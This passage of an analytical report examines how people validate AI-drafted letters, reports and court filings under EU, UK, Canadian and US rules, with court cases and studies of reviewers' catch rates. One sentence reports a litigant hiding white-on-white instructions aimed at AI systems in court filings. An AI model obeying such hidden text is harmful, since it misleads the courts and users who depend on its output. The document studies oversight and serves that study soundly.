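Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the agency. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 27, as the law firm DLA Piper notes, certain deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights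 before they start using it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. The agency would therefore have to write down its arrangements in advance, but it would still have to decide how many letters its officers read and how closely.

These duties are not yet in force. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

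In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hirvonen and Westerling doubt that human oversight deserves this much weight. They compare Article 14 of the original proposal for the Act with Article 17, on quality management, and argue that for public administration, legislators should concentrate on mandatory quality management systems, meaning procedures for testing, monitoring and correcting the whole process. Such systems suit recurring faults, such as an appeal paragraph missing from every draft, which a routine count would reveal within a day. The adopted Act includes both articles, but Article 17 applies to providers, so an agency that buys its system relies on its supplier's quality management and has no such duty under that article for its own letters.

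### Review instead of a label

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act's original timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start of this duty, which is separate from the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed.

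This rule covers the agency's annual report because its figures on refusals and waiting times are a matter of public interest. If AI drafts the report, the agency must label it unless somebody reviews the text and the agency takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. An analyst's careful review is not enough on its own.

Article 50(4) does not define how thorough the review must be. Spending forty hours tracing every figure to the payment records would presumably qualify, but so might spending a morning reading for style, which would leave a wrong refusal rate in place. The rule gives organisations a reason to claim that they reviewed a text, because the claim removes a label that might make readers distrust it, but much less reason to review it well. An organisation can also hold the editorial responsibility itself, so the exception doesn't depend on naming an individual.

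By contrast, the web version of the FRC's AI guidance opens with a warning that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF, that no person verified the conversion, and that it may contain errors or omissions. The warning refers readers to the original PDF as the official version. This is more informative than a label disclosing only that AI was involved, because readers learn that nobody checked the text and where to find a version they can rely on.

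The warning does not prevent errors. On the web page, a sentence about the parts of a system that are not language models breaks off, then appears again in full with slightly different wording. A reader would have to open the PDF to find out whether the conversion caused this. This fault is harmless, but an auditor who relied on the web page would find a missing "not" harder to detect.

### Testing instead of review

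Under the FRC's guidance, an audit firm decides how much confidence it needs in an output, based on how its auditors will use and rely on it. The guidance has no levels and no list of high-risk uses. The firm builds confidence from four sources: the design of the tool, its certification, the training and rules for staff, and human review. More of one can partly make up for less of another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a less extensive review may be appropriate. Reviewers may have to do more if the tests find frequent faults. They may also have to do more if staff write their own instructions to the tool, because central tests are then a weaker guide to how it will perform in daily use.

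When the agency's officers caught 80% of harmful errors, 1% of the letters they released still contained one. A better tool that makes harmful errors in only 1% of drafts would match that rate without review. But to show that the tool's error rate was that low, the firm would need about 300 test cases that resemble the real work, with no harmful errors in any of them, according to the rule of three. The supplier's next update could then make the test result out of date, which is why the FRC lists material changes to a tool's components among the reasons to recertify it.

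The two invented examples in the guidance strike this balance differently. For summaries of board minutes, the imaginary firm considers a more complex tool that might, in theory, produce summaries good enough to need only a lighter review. It decides that this is too uncertain, and that it would be more efficient to use a simple tool and have an auditor read the minutes. Because she will read them, the firm can also tolerate more faults when it certifies the tool. She has to look more closely at the relevant minutes whenever the summary conflicts with what she knows about the company or affects her assessment of risk.

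In the contracts example, no auditor reviews each classification, and the firm treats the tool's performance in tests as a good indication of its performance in use. The tool still refers uncertain classifications to an auditor, and the audit team considers whether the overall result fits its understanding of the company. Auditors also test every contract the tool selects, so a contract wrongly marked as high-risk wastes some of their time but does little other harm. Missing a high-risk contract is more serious because nobody is due to examine it. The firm tells auditors to watch for signs of missed contracts while they test the others, but this is a much weaker safeguard.

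When people do review an output, the FRC expects them to consider whether it suits its intended use and whether it is complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what they know about the company. They may need to form an independent view to compare it with. For instance, an auditor who receives an AI-generated list of possible misstatements might also identify the risks herself. This guards against omissions better than Oregon's list, because she can compare the output with something the tool did not supply.

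How much review is needed depends on the risk that remains after the other measures, how far review can reduce it, and the damage to the audit if reviewers miss a fault. The FRC also acknowledges that reviewers may not reliably identify some faults, and gives this as a reason for a firm to control more tightly when and how staff use a tool. However, the guidance does not require firms to measure what share of faults reviewers catch. A firm could therefore certify a weaker tool by relying on human review it had never tested.

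Medicines regulators have drafted a stricter version of this exchange. Annex 22 is a proposed addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, the standards that inspectors apply to medicine factories. The European Commission published a draft in July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. The provisions described here come from that draft, and any adopted version may differ.

The draft Annex 22 treats uses of AI as critical if they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For critical uses, it covers only models that stay fixed once in operation and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models for these uses. They may use such models for non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff must make sure that the outputs are suitable.

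If a manufacturer has tested a model less because the model informs a human operator's decision, it must keep records of the human part of the process. Every output may need to be reviewed or tested, depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested. The manufacturer must also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, as it would for any other manual process. These requirements come closer than the other four schemes to assessing how good the human check is.

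The FRC and the draft Annex 22 both let an organisation substitute human review for testing, but only the draft sets a point beyond which human review is not enough. If a benefits regulator adopted the draft's rule and treated letters that cut payments as critical, the benefits agency could not use a language model to draft them, however carefully its officers read each one. The ban would prevent the model's errors that officers miss, but the agency would lose any time the model saves, and officers writing the letters by hand would make their own mistakes.

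### The agency's outputs in Canada and Oregon

The Canadian and Oregon rules treat the agency's three outputs very differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that summarise a client's information for an officer deciding whether that client is eligible. It excludes calculations under fixed rules, and it excludes research, programme evaluation and the drafting of documents as long as they do not affect anyone's rights or interests. Systems outside the directive remain subject to other rules, such as those on privacy and security.

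| Output | Government of Canada | State of Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Outside the directive | Low-risk: a reviewer verifies the critical facts |
| Letter that words an officer's decision | Probably outside the directive | Higher-risk: the agency must set its own detailed requirements |
| Letter from a system that also helps decide the award | Inside the directive, at a level that depends on the score | Higher-risk, as above |
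| Annual report | Outside the directive | Unclear: it does not affect rights, but it is not internal |

The two schemes agree fairly well about meeting notes, though Oregon asks for a check, whereas the agency's figures suggested that checking each set of notes would cost more than it saved. A quick scan by someone who attended the meeting might cost less than the £5 in that calculation, which would remove the disagreement.

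They differ most over the letters. A Canadian department could argue that an AI system is only drafting a document when it writes the letter after an officer has decided to reduce a payment. A claimant might reply that a letter that omits the appeal deadline affects her rights, because she may lose the chance to challenge the decision. The Government of Canada's guide has no example that settles this. The argument would not arise in Oregon, because review there depends on the release of an output, and someone would have to take responsibility for the letter either way.

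If the agency's system also helped to decide the award, the Canadian directive would apply in full. The agency would have to tell claimants how to challenge a decision, so a letter that omitted the appeal deadline could breach the directive whether or not an officer had read it. Yet both the earlier version and the consultation draft would allow a Level II system to reduce the payment without an officer's involvement in the case. On the agency's figures, checking each letter costs £30 and prevents £600 of expected loss, so the agency would have good reason to do more than the directive requires.

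Oregon's list of critical facts would help with the amount and the regulation, two of the three items in the agency's minimum check. It would not reliably help with the third, the appeal deadline, so the agency would have to require that the letter include it.

The annual report receives the least attention relative to the harm it could do. The Canadian directive does not cover it, and it does not fit Oregon's description of low-risk work because the public will read it. Oregon's general rule would still require a responsible person to confirm that the report was correct, but it does not specify how closely to check the figures. The agency estimated that one harmful error in the report could do £500,000 of damage, but neither scheme would lead the agency to spend forty hours looking for one.

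Later reuse can also change an output's class. Notes of a meeting about a claimant's case become part of an administrative decision when a caseworker uses them to decide the claim. Canadian departments must update their assessment when the scope of a system changes, but a department would first have to notice that caseworkers had started using the notes this way.

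## The validator

Whichever rules apply to the agency's letters, somebody has to check each letter and be able to stop it. That person, the validator, needs access to the relevant information, enough knowledge to judge it, enough time, and the authority to refuse. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. For example, an expert with plenty of time still can't check a letter against a file she isn't allowed to open.

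The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has a similar list in *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit. Reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a system's decisions. The toolkit covers time separately, by calling for a manageable caseload. It was written for decisions about people rather than for drafts, and it links poor review to the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. If officers approve every award a system recommends without checking it, claimants may lose the protection of that right even though a person approved each award.

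### What is left when a condition is missing

An officer who sees only the letter can correct its spelling and notice that it gives two different start dates, but she cannot tell that £365 should be £356, because nothing in the letter shows it. Her check amounts to proofreading, although the agency may record it as a review. A file can also contain text that software reads but a reviewer does not see. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* describes a litigant who hid tiny white-on-white instructions to AI systems in court filings.

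A validator who has the payment record open but knows little about the benefit can match the figures. She can't judge whether the regulation applies to this claimant, and she may not know that the letter should mention an appeal. The ICO lists experience separately from knowledge, which matters here because a new officer may know the rules from the manual but not that employers often report seasonal workers' wages twice.

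Some failures that look like a lack of knowledge can be failures to make a basic check. In *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), a US lawyer admitted filing an appeal brief that contained non-existent authority and made-up quotations. He had realised that he lacked experience in appeals and hired a paralegal to help draft the brief, which he then read, finalised and filed. He did not need that experience to look up whether the cases in the brief existed.

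Lack of time weakens every part of the check. In Lijo's search model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, an officer has an 83% chance of finding it in nine minutes but only a 33% chance in two. Spending nine minutes on each of 10,000 letters a month takes 1,500 hours. If each officer can spend 120 hours a month on checking, the agency needs about thirteen officers. With five, it has 3.6 minutes for each letter, and under the model they would find about half of the errors. They may also drop the slowest work first, which is likely to be looking for what the letter leaves out.

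Hopkins describes a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but produces work that takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. He argues that using it may still be sensible, but the organisation should know who is doing the extra work. If the organisation counts the ten minutes as a saving and cuts staff accordingly, it removes the time needed for checking.

Without authority, the officer may find the error but be unable to stop the letter from going out. Her catch rate could be excellent without reducing the escape rate. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. They warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

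An officer may also have authority that she can hardly use. Suppose releasing a letter takes one click, while refusing it takes a form, a manager's consent and an explanation for the missed target. The ICO wants reviewers to be able to influence senior decisions, with job descriptions that reflect those reporting lines. It also tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. The agency could use such a log as a rough test of whether officers are checking the drafts. If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and officers catch 60% of those errors, 1,000 letters should produce about thirty corrections or refusals. If the log contains none, either the drafts have become much better or the officers have stopped checking. To find out which, the agency could try what the ICO calls mystery shopping, deliberately supplying misleading information to test whether the reviewers'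 input is meaningful.

### Validating the annual report

The agency's annual report shows what a full validation involves. The analyst who validates it has about forty hours. One passage of the AI's draft reads:

*The agency received 60,000 claims and refused 12.4% of them, down from 14.1% last year, after it introduced a shorter form. Half of claimants had a decision within 23 days. In a survey, 81% found the new form easier.*

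She begins by listing the claims. These three sentences contain at least eight: the number of claims, the two refusal rates, the fall between them, the suggestion that the form contributed to it, the waiting time, the existence of the survey and its result. "Down from" needs its own line because, if she listed only the numbers, she could tick both refusal rates without asking whether they are comparable.

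The whole report contains, say, 120 claims, too many to trace thoroughly, so she ranks them by the harm an error would do. The refusal rate goes near the top because legislators will quote it and may change the benefit in response. The total number of benefit claims also ranks high, since several other figures depend on it. The month an office moved to a new building can go near the bottom. She marks 25 claims as critical and allows an hour for each. The other 95 take about two minutes each, about three hours in all.

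To verify the critical claims, she goes to sources that the AI did not produce. She runs her own count on the agency's records and finds 7,440 refusals among 60,000 claims, which is 12.4%. Last year's published report does give 14.1%, but according to its notes, the agency left withdrawn claims out of the total. This year's draft includes them. Claimants withdrew 7,200 claims this year, and without those the rate is 7,440 ÷ 52,800, or 14.1%. The draft's most newsworthy statement, that refusals fell, is therefore false, although both its percentages are correct. She also rejects the suggestion about the shorter form, since there is no fall to explain. She then looks for the survey and finds that nobody carried one out.

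She spends another ten hours looking for omissions. Before reading the draft closely, she lists what a reader would need to be told, using last year's report, the law that requires the report and this year's data tables. If she read the draft first, she might treat its contents as the list. The tables show that 6,000 claimants waited more than 90 days. The draft gives only the 23-day median, which would be the same if those people had waited a year.

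The analyst rejects the draft, and a colleague has the AI system correct it. The system may change sentences nobody asked it to change, so the analyst uses software to mark every difference between the two versions. She rechecks the changed passages and anything that depends on them.

She then records which claims she checked, against which sources, what she found and what she decided. She should also list what she did not check. If she wrote only "reviewed, no concerns", the record would look the same whether she had traced 25 figures or none. A manager who later learned that a minor claim was wrong could not tell whether the analyst had missed the error or had never checked the claim.

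Finally, the analyst ties her approval to one version by recording the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated by software that in practice changes if anyone alters even one character. A file name is a poor way to identify the version, because several people can each save a "final" draft. Whoever publishes the report checks that the file on the website has the same fingerprint. She has to approve the finished PDF rather than the text that went to the designer, since a table can lose a row in layout. The custodian later stores the approved version. Her approval does not cover a press release that an AI system writes from the report, because that is a new output.

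### JMOR: the wrong draft

A Florida lawyer told a court that he had done nearly all of this but made a mistake at the last step. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), he asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review an order that set aside a default, which is an entry against a party who has not responded in time. In his petition, he claimed that the court had "repeatedly entertained, and granted" such reviews, citing a case that does not exist and real cases that did not support the claim. The court has no jurisdiction over such requests. It dismissed the petition on 30 June 2026 and ordered him to show why it should not sanction him.

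He replied that he normally has AI software research and draft a document, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so here and removed all the false citations, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. The court did not decide whether this was true, but held that filing the wrong draft would not excuse him for failing to verify the citations in his filing. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court document represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", so checking a different version is not enough.

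Hopkins takes the case to show that a good review offers no protection if a different version then leaves the organisation. That general point is right, and comparing fingerprints would have exposed the mix-up in seconds, but the court's opinion gives reason to doubt that the review was good. The lawyer also sent the court the petition he said he had meant to file, and it cited none of the law that decided the matter against him. The court traced that law back to 1979 and listed six more decisions that apply it.

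Even on the lawyer's own account, filing the right version would have removed the invented citations but left a petition that the court had no power to grant. He could have verified every citation in the draft without discovering this. He needed to research, separately from the draft, whether this court could hear this kind of request. He promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct draft, which addresses the mix-up but not his failure to find the law on the court's power. The court found that this failure breached his duty of competence and referred him to the Florida Bar, which can discipline lawyers.

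### Arbuckle: the copied certificate

On the same day, 12 August 2026, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal ruled in *Arbuckle v. Tanner*. A father representing himself had appealed against an order on parenting time and child support. The court's rules required a transcript of the trial from a certified court reporter. According to *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026), the father certified that he had ordered one from a transcription company. He later admitted using several AI tools to prepare his appeal materials.

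The mother's lawyer first noticed that the father's transcript was incomplete, and the court allowed him to file another. She had meanwhile ordered her own from a different service, and she found 39 discrepancies between the two, according to Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026). Some of the testimony in the father's version did not match what the witnesses had said, and whole exchanges between the lawyers and the judge were missing. She then called the court reporter whose certification appeared on the father's version, who said she had neither transcribed nor certified it.

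Comparing the two transcripts showed that at least one was wrong, but not which one. The call proved that the certification was false, but the transcript itself might still have been accurate, and the father argued that the testimony he relied on remained materially consistent with the audio recording. Together, the two checks gave the lawyer a strong case that the court could not rely on the father's version. To settle any single discrepancy, somebody would have had to listen to the recording.

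The false certification carried the reporter's name, registration number and signature. The father said that an AI tool had copied it from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge. The court considered his reasons immaterial because he knew that he had not followed the rules. In a passage quoted by LIANS, the insurer of Nova Scotia's lawyers, the judge describes his conduct as "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and adds that, without a diligent opposing lawyer, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record. The court dismissed the appeal.

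Hopkins notes that nobody found the problem by "staring harder at the same document". The agency's officers face the same difficulty with a payslip or a doctor's letter in a claimant's file. An officer confirming a payslip should call the employer on a number from the agency's own records, because a forged payslip can include a false telephone number. The agency also can't rely on claimants to do its checking. The mother in *Arbuckle* had a lawyer with a reason to doubt the transcript and the means to order another, but few claimants who receive a letter about their benefit have either.

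A genuine certification does not guarantee accuracy either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) quotes an Indiana appeal court's opinion about an official transcript, which state rules require the court reporter to certify as correct. The transcript attributed an objection to the bailiff, and the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court. The judges thought generative AI might have helped produce it but did not establish this.

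An Ohio court reporter described by Court News Ohio is in a much better position to check. She attends every hearing, monitors the recording and can isolate one speaker's voice to get the wording right. She and her judge estimate that starting from an AI transcript has halved the time she needs to produce a certified one, but their estimate does not cover accuracy. By that estimate, she still spends half as long as before on each transcript, and she can check it against the recording, which the AI did not produce. A draft bill from the Minnesota Legislative Coordinating Commission would similarly define human oversight of AI-made court records as "active review, verification, and certification" by a qualified person.

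### Countersigning managers and bank model validators

A manager who countersigns a letter has approved it, but she has validated it only if she checked it herself. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports a Mississippi case in which both sides filed documents with citations that AI had invented. On each side, one lawyer had used AI without verifying the result, and another had signed electronically without reviewing the filing. The judge called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". Nothing in the report suggests that the lawyers who signed lacked the knowledge or the authority to refuse. The four conditions make a proper check possible but don't ensure that anyone does it.

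The manager's signature can still be useful if she reads the validator's record, asks about the claims nobody checked and makes sure the fingerprint matches. The agency should not count her signature as a second check when estimating how many errors go undetected, unless she also checks the letter for errors.

A bank's model validator tests a whole model, such as one that estimates how likely borrowers are to default, by examining its data, its assumptions and how its estimates compare with what happened. On 17 April 2026, three banking regulators replaced the main US guidance on this work, which dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces the new guidance and rescinds the old. The Federal Reserve has also replaced its 2011 letter, known as SR 11-7, which people outside banking still cite as a template for checking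 AI.

The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve treats as part of sound model risk management. The consultancy iason summarises it as independent, expert review with enough authority to influence changes to a model. Those qualities would also serve the agency's validator, who uses them to stop a letter rather than to get a model changed.

The guidance would be a poor template for the agency in other ways. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of both. The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. A supplier who tells the agency that its drafting tool "meets US model validation guidance" is therefore citing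 guidance that doesn't cover such tools and that banks don't have to follow.

### Whether the person who prompted the AI may validate its output

The person who prompts an AI system gives it instructions and chooses its source material. She can often validate the output with the least effort because she already knows the case. She may also be the best validator of meeting notes if she attended the meeting and can check the notes against her memory.

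The validator may repeat her own mistakes. If she attached last year's earnings statement by accident, she will probably check the letter against the same statement and find that the figures match. She also knows what she meant the letter to say, so she may not notice that a claimant could read it differently. She may also want to be finished with it. The ICO asks for independent reviewers, but *Human review* does not say whether someone who supplied the AI's material can be independent enough to check the result.

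Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 letters with a harmful error, 30 are wrong because of what the caseworker gave the system and 70 because of what the system did with it. If she checks her own letters, she catches 60% of the 70 and none of the 30, which makes 42. A colleague who opens the payment record for herself catches 60% of both groups, which makes 60. If 5% of letters have a harmful error and each one sent out costs £20,000, the 18 extra catches are worth £180 per letter checked. The agency should use the colleague even if her check costs £60 and the caseworker's costs £30. For a meeting note, where an error costs £100, the same improvement is worth 90p per note.

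The colleague knows the case less well and could be worse at spotting what the system got wrong. In this example, she would still catch more errors than the caseworker if she found over 42% of them. The assumption that the caseworker catches none of her own mistakes is also harsh, since she may notice the wrong year when she reopens the statement. The agency could estimate the real shares by having colleagues recheck a few hundred letters that caseworkers had validated themselves.

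Until it has done that, a sensible rule would let people validate their own meeting notes but require someone else to validate the annual report and any letter that cuts or refuses a payment. If an office has only one caseworker, she can check the letter against a newly opened payment record instead of the documents she attached, and a colleague elsewhere can verify the amount, the regulation and the appeal deadline. The rule has to apply to whoever chose the material, even if she never typed a prompt. When the agency's system drafts letters automatically from the case file, the caseworker who put last year's statement in that file should not be the one who checks the letter.

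## How well people catch AI errors

The agency's calculations have so far used an invented figure of 60% for the share of harmful errors that an officer finds in its letters. To measure a real catch rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they plant errors in AI outputs or use questions whose answers they already know. The strongest experiments of this kind have tested doctors. In the experiment most similar to checking the agency's letters, the doctors found only about a third of the faulty drafts.

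### Doctors and known errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary-care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. Most doctors did not correct the faulty drafts, and on average they missed two thirds of them, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* If the agency's officers missed errors at the same rate, 3.3% of its letters would still contain a harmful error after checking, compared with 2% at the catch rate the agency assumed. The check would still save far more than it costs.

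No patient was waiting for these replies, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafting function and needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. But a doctor can shorten a reply without noticing that it gives the wrong dose, so frequent editing does not show that doctors catch errors.

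People also miss errors in each other's work. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. A low catch rate for AI errors therefore does not by itself show that using AI drafts leads to worse letters than officers would write themselves.

A randomised trial gives better evidence of the harm that AI errors do. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each of 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the doctors and gave the other 22 error-free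 ones. Three assessors, who did not know which doctor was in which group, scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These scores don't directly measure how often doctors caught errors, but they allow a rough estimate. If the doctors in the flawed group did as well as the comparison group on their three sound cases, they must have got about 62% of the three flawed ones right. Some may have done so without catching anything, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial shows how much the errors hurt performance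 but not whether doctors with a sometimes faulty AI do worse than doctors with none.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions before seeing answers from CORA, an AI system that looks up medical sources and cites them. The doctors then judged whether the sources supported CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

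The paper reports that when CORA gave a wrong answer, doctors who had started with the right one kept it 65% of the time. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctor had started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer, and none of these decisions ended up right. By the paper's counts, then, doctors finished with the correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases, which is again about a third. Because doctors avoided CORA's errors only when they already had the right answer, the agency's officer has reason to work out the award from the payment record before she reads the figure in the letter.

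Pathologists reading tissue samples seem to have done better, though the AI in these studies classified or measured images rather than writing prose. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), each pathologist worked both with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). More observations improved than worsened after AI help. Accuracy fell in 32, and 12 of those met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the advice did slightly more harm than good on one measure. Experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those moves were from right to wrong. The paper's automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 moves divided by all 560 assessments.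 The share of wrong advice that the experts accepted would be higher.

Human review has worked much better than this in at least one setting. The drop in clinically significant errors that O'Kane and colleagues report for speech-recognition notes would mean that reviewers corrected nearly nine in ten of the faulty notes. But clinicians reviewing their own dictation know what they said, an advantage that an officer reading about a stranger lacks. Review also took time in simulations of AI scribes that O'Kane and colleagues cite, where clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

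Failures in law are well documented, but measurements of how often people catch AI errors there are much weaker. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) treats the rate at which lawyers catch incorrect output as the most important one to know. It argues, without testing this, that they can find a missed precedent only by redoing the research. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, but the survey relied on self-reports. None of the experiments above tested auditors or benefits officers. The agency can conclude from them that it isn't safe to assume a 60% catch rate, but they don't provide a figure to use instead.

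### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-supported explanation for generative AI, because the researchers in the Pakistani trial decided at random who received the planted errors. The idea is much older. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), examined automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. On that account, an officer who skims an AI-drafted letter because the last fifty were fine isn't necessarily lazy, since she is giving her attention to work where she expects trouble.

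Many writers add that fluent text makes errors harder to catch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* suggests that fluent explanations make a model's answers more credible. Bara claims that polished AI output needs more scrutiny than human work but gets less. This is plausible, since a clumsy sentence used to be a fair sign that a colleague had written in a hurry. But neither work tests it. A proper test would give reviewers the same errors in fluent and in clumsy prose, which none of the experiments above did.

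The claim that vigilance falls as systems become more reliable is also largely an inference from older work. Bara cites Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators of a more reliable system get less practice and so become less able to step in when it fails. If that holds for letters, experiments will tend to overstate real catch rates, because most experiments include many AI errors. Half the recommendations in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial were wrong, and CORA was wrong one time in eight. An agency officer who reads 40 letters a day at a 5% error rate meets two harmful errors a day. If the supplier cuts the rate to 1%, she meets two a week. The lung trial is mildly reassuring, because its pathologists adopted few of the model's errors even though the model was rarely wrong. But they had the tissue in front of them, and the trial did not test whether their attention changed with the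 error rate.

Anchoring means judging from a starting point and adjusting too little. An officer who first reads that the payment will be £365 may look for reasons why £365 is right. Evidence of anchoring with generative AI is limited. The doctors who gave up a correct answer after seeing CORA's wrong one were not anchored on the AI, because they had already recorded their own. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), some doctors saw the AI's opinion first and others saw it second. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore did not remove the benefit of having it, but this result concerns overall accuracy and does not show how often each group accepted the AI's mistakes.

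Reviewers can also be too suspicious. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong at first, the doctor still failed to reach the right answer in 61 of 171 cases. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It says the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. A remedy that only makes officers more distrustful could therefore lead them to wrongly change sound letters.

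### More output, less review

Programmers leave unusually good records of their reviews. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

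Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests with a human-written review comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while people continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled their silent approvals. It looks as if reviewers could read only a fixed number carefully and simply approved the rest. However, some may have read carefully before approving without comment, and the records do not show how long anyone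 looked.

None of this clearly increased faults. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. AI-written changes did not seem to lead to disproportionately many bug fixes in the following two weeks.

The study can't supply a catch rate because nobody knows how many defects the code contained, so it doesn't show that the lost reviews were worth little. The results would fit a fall in human catch rates offset by better drafts or automated reviewers. They would equally fit a build-up of undiscovered defects, because developers revert only the changes they know to be bad. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since lenient reviewers merge more. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

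The number of problems can also grow when their share of the output does not. The researchers estimate that each developer's reverts rose to 1.4 times their former number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. If the agency sent three times as many letters and the same share drew complaints, three times as many claimants would complain.

There is some evidence that reviewers at one company did not simply approve AI-written code without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. However, the company was unusual in having no limits on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories, and its developers chose when and how much to use AI.

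*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey of code covering 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, supports the same conclusion. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their initial level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for code with no traceable AI use. The similar declines suggest that heavier workloads, and not just misplaced trust in AI, may have reduced reviewing. But the method detects only AI use that leaves a trace, so some of the code in the second group was probably AI-assisted too.

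Tate and Yang, information-management researchers in New Zealand, describe the same pressure from the reviewer's side in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*. Their article is a comment piece based on an industry panel for business students and on conversations with organisations. They do not say how many people they spoke to, or how they chose or questioned them. In their account, the drafter used to do about 80% of the work and now does less than 20%, leaving the rest to an expert reviewer. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Some burn out and leave, and the junior colleagues who replace them may trust the text more and sign it off faster.

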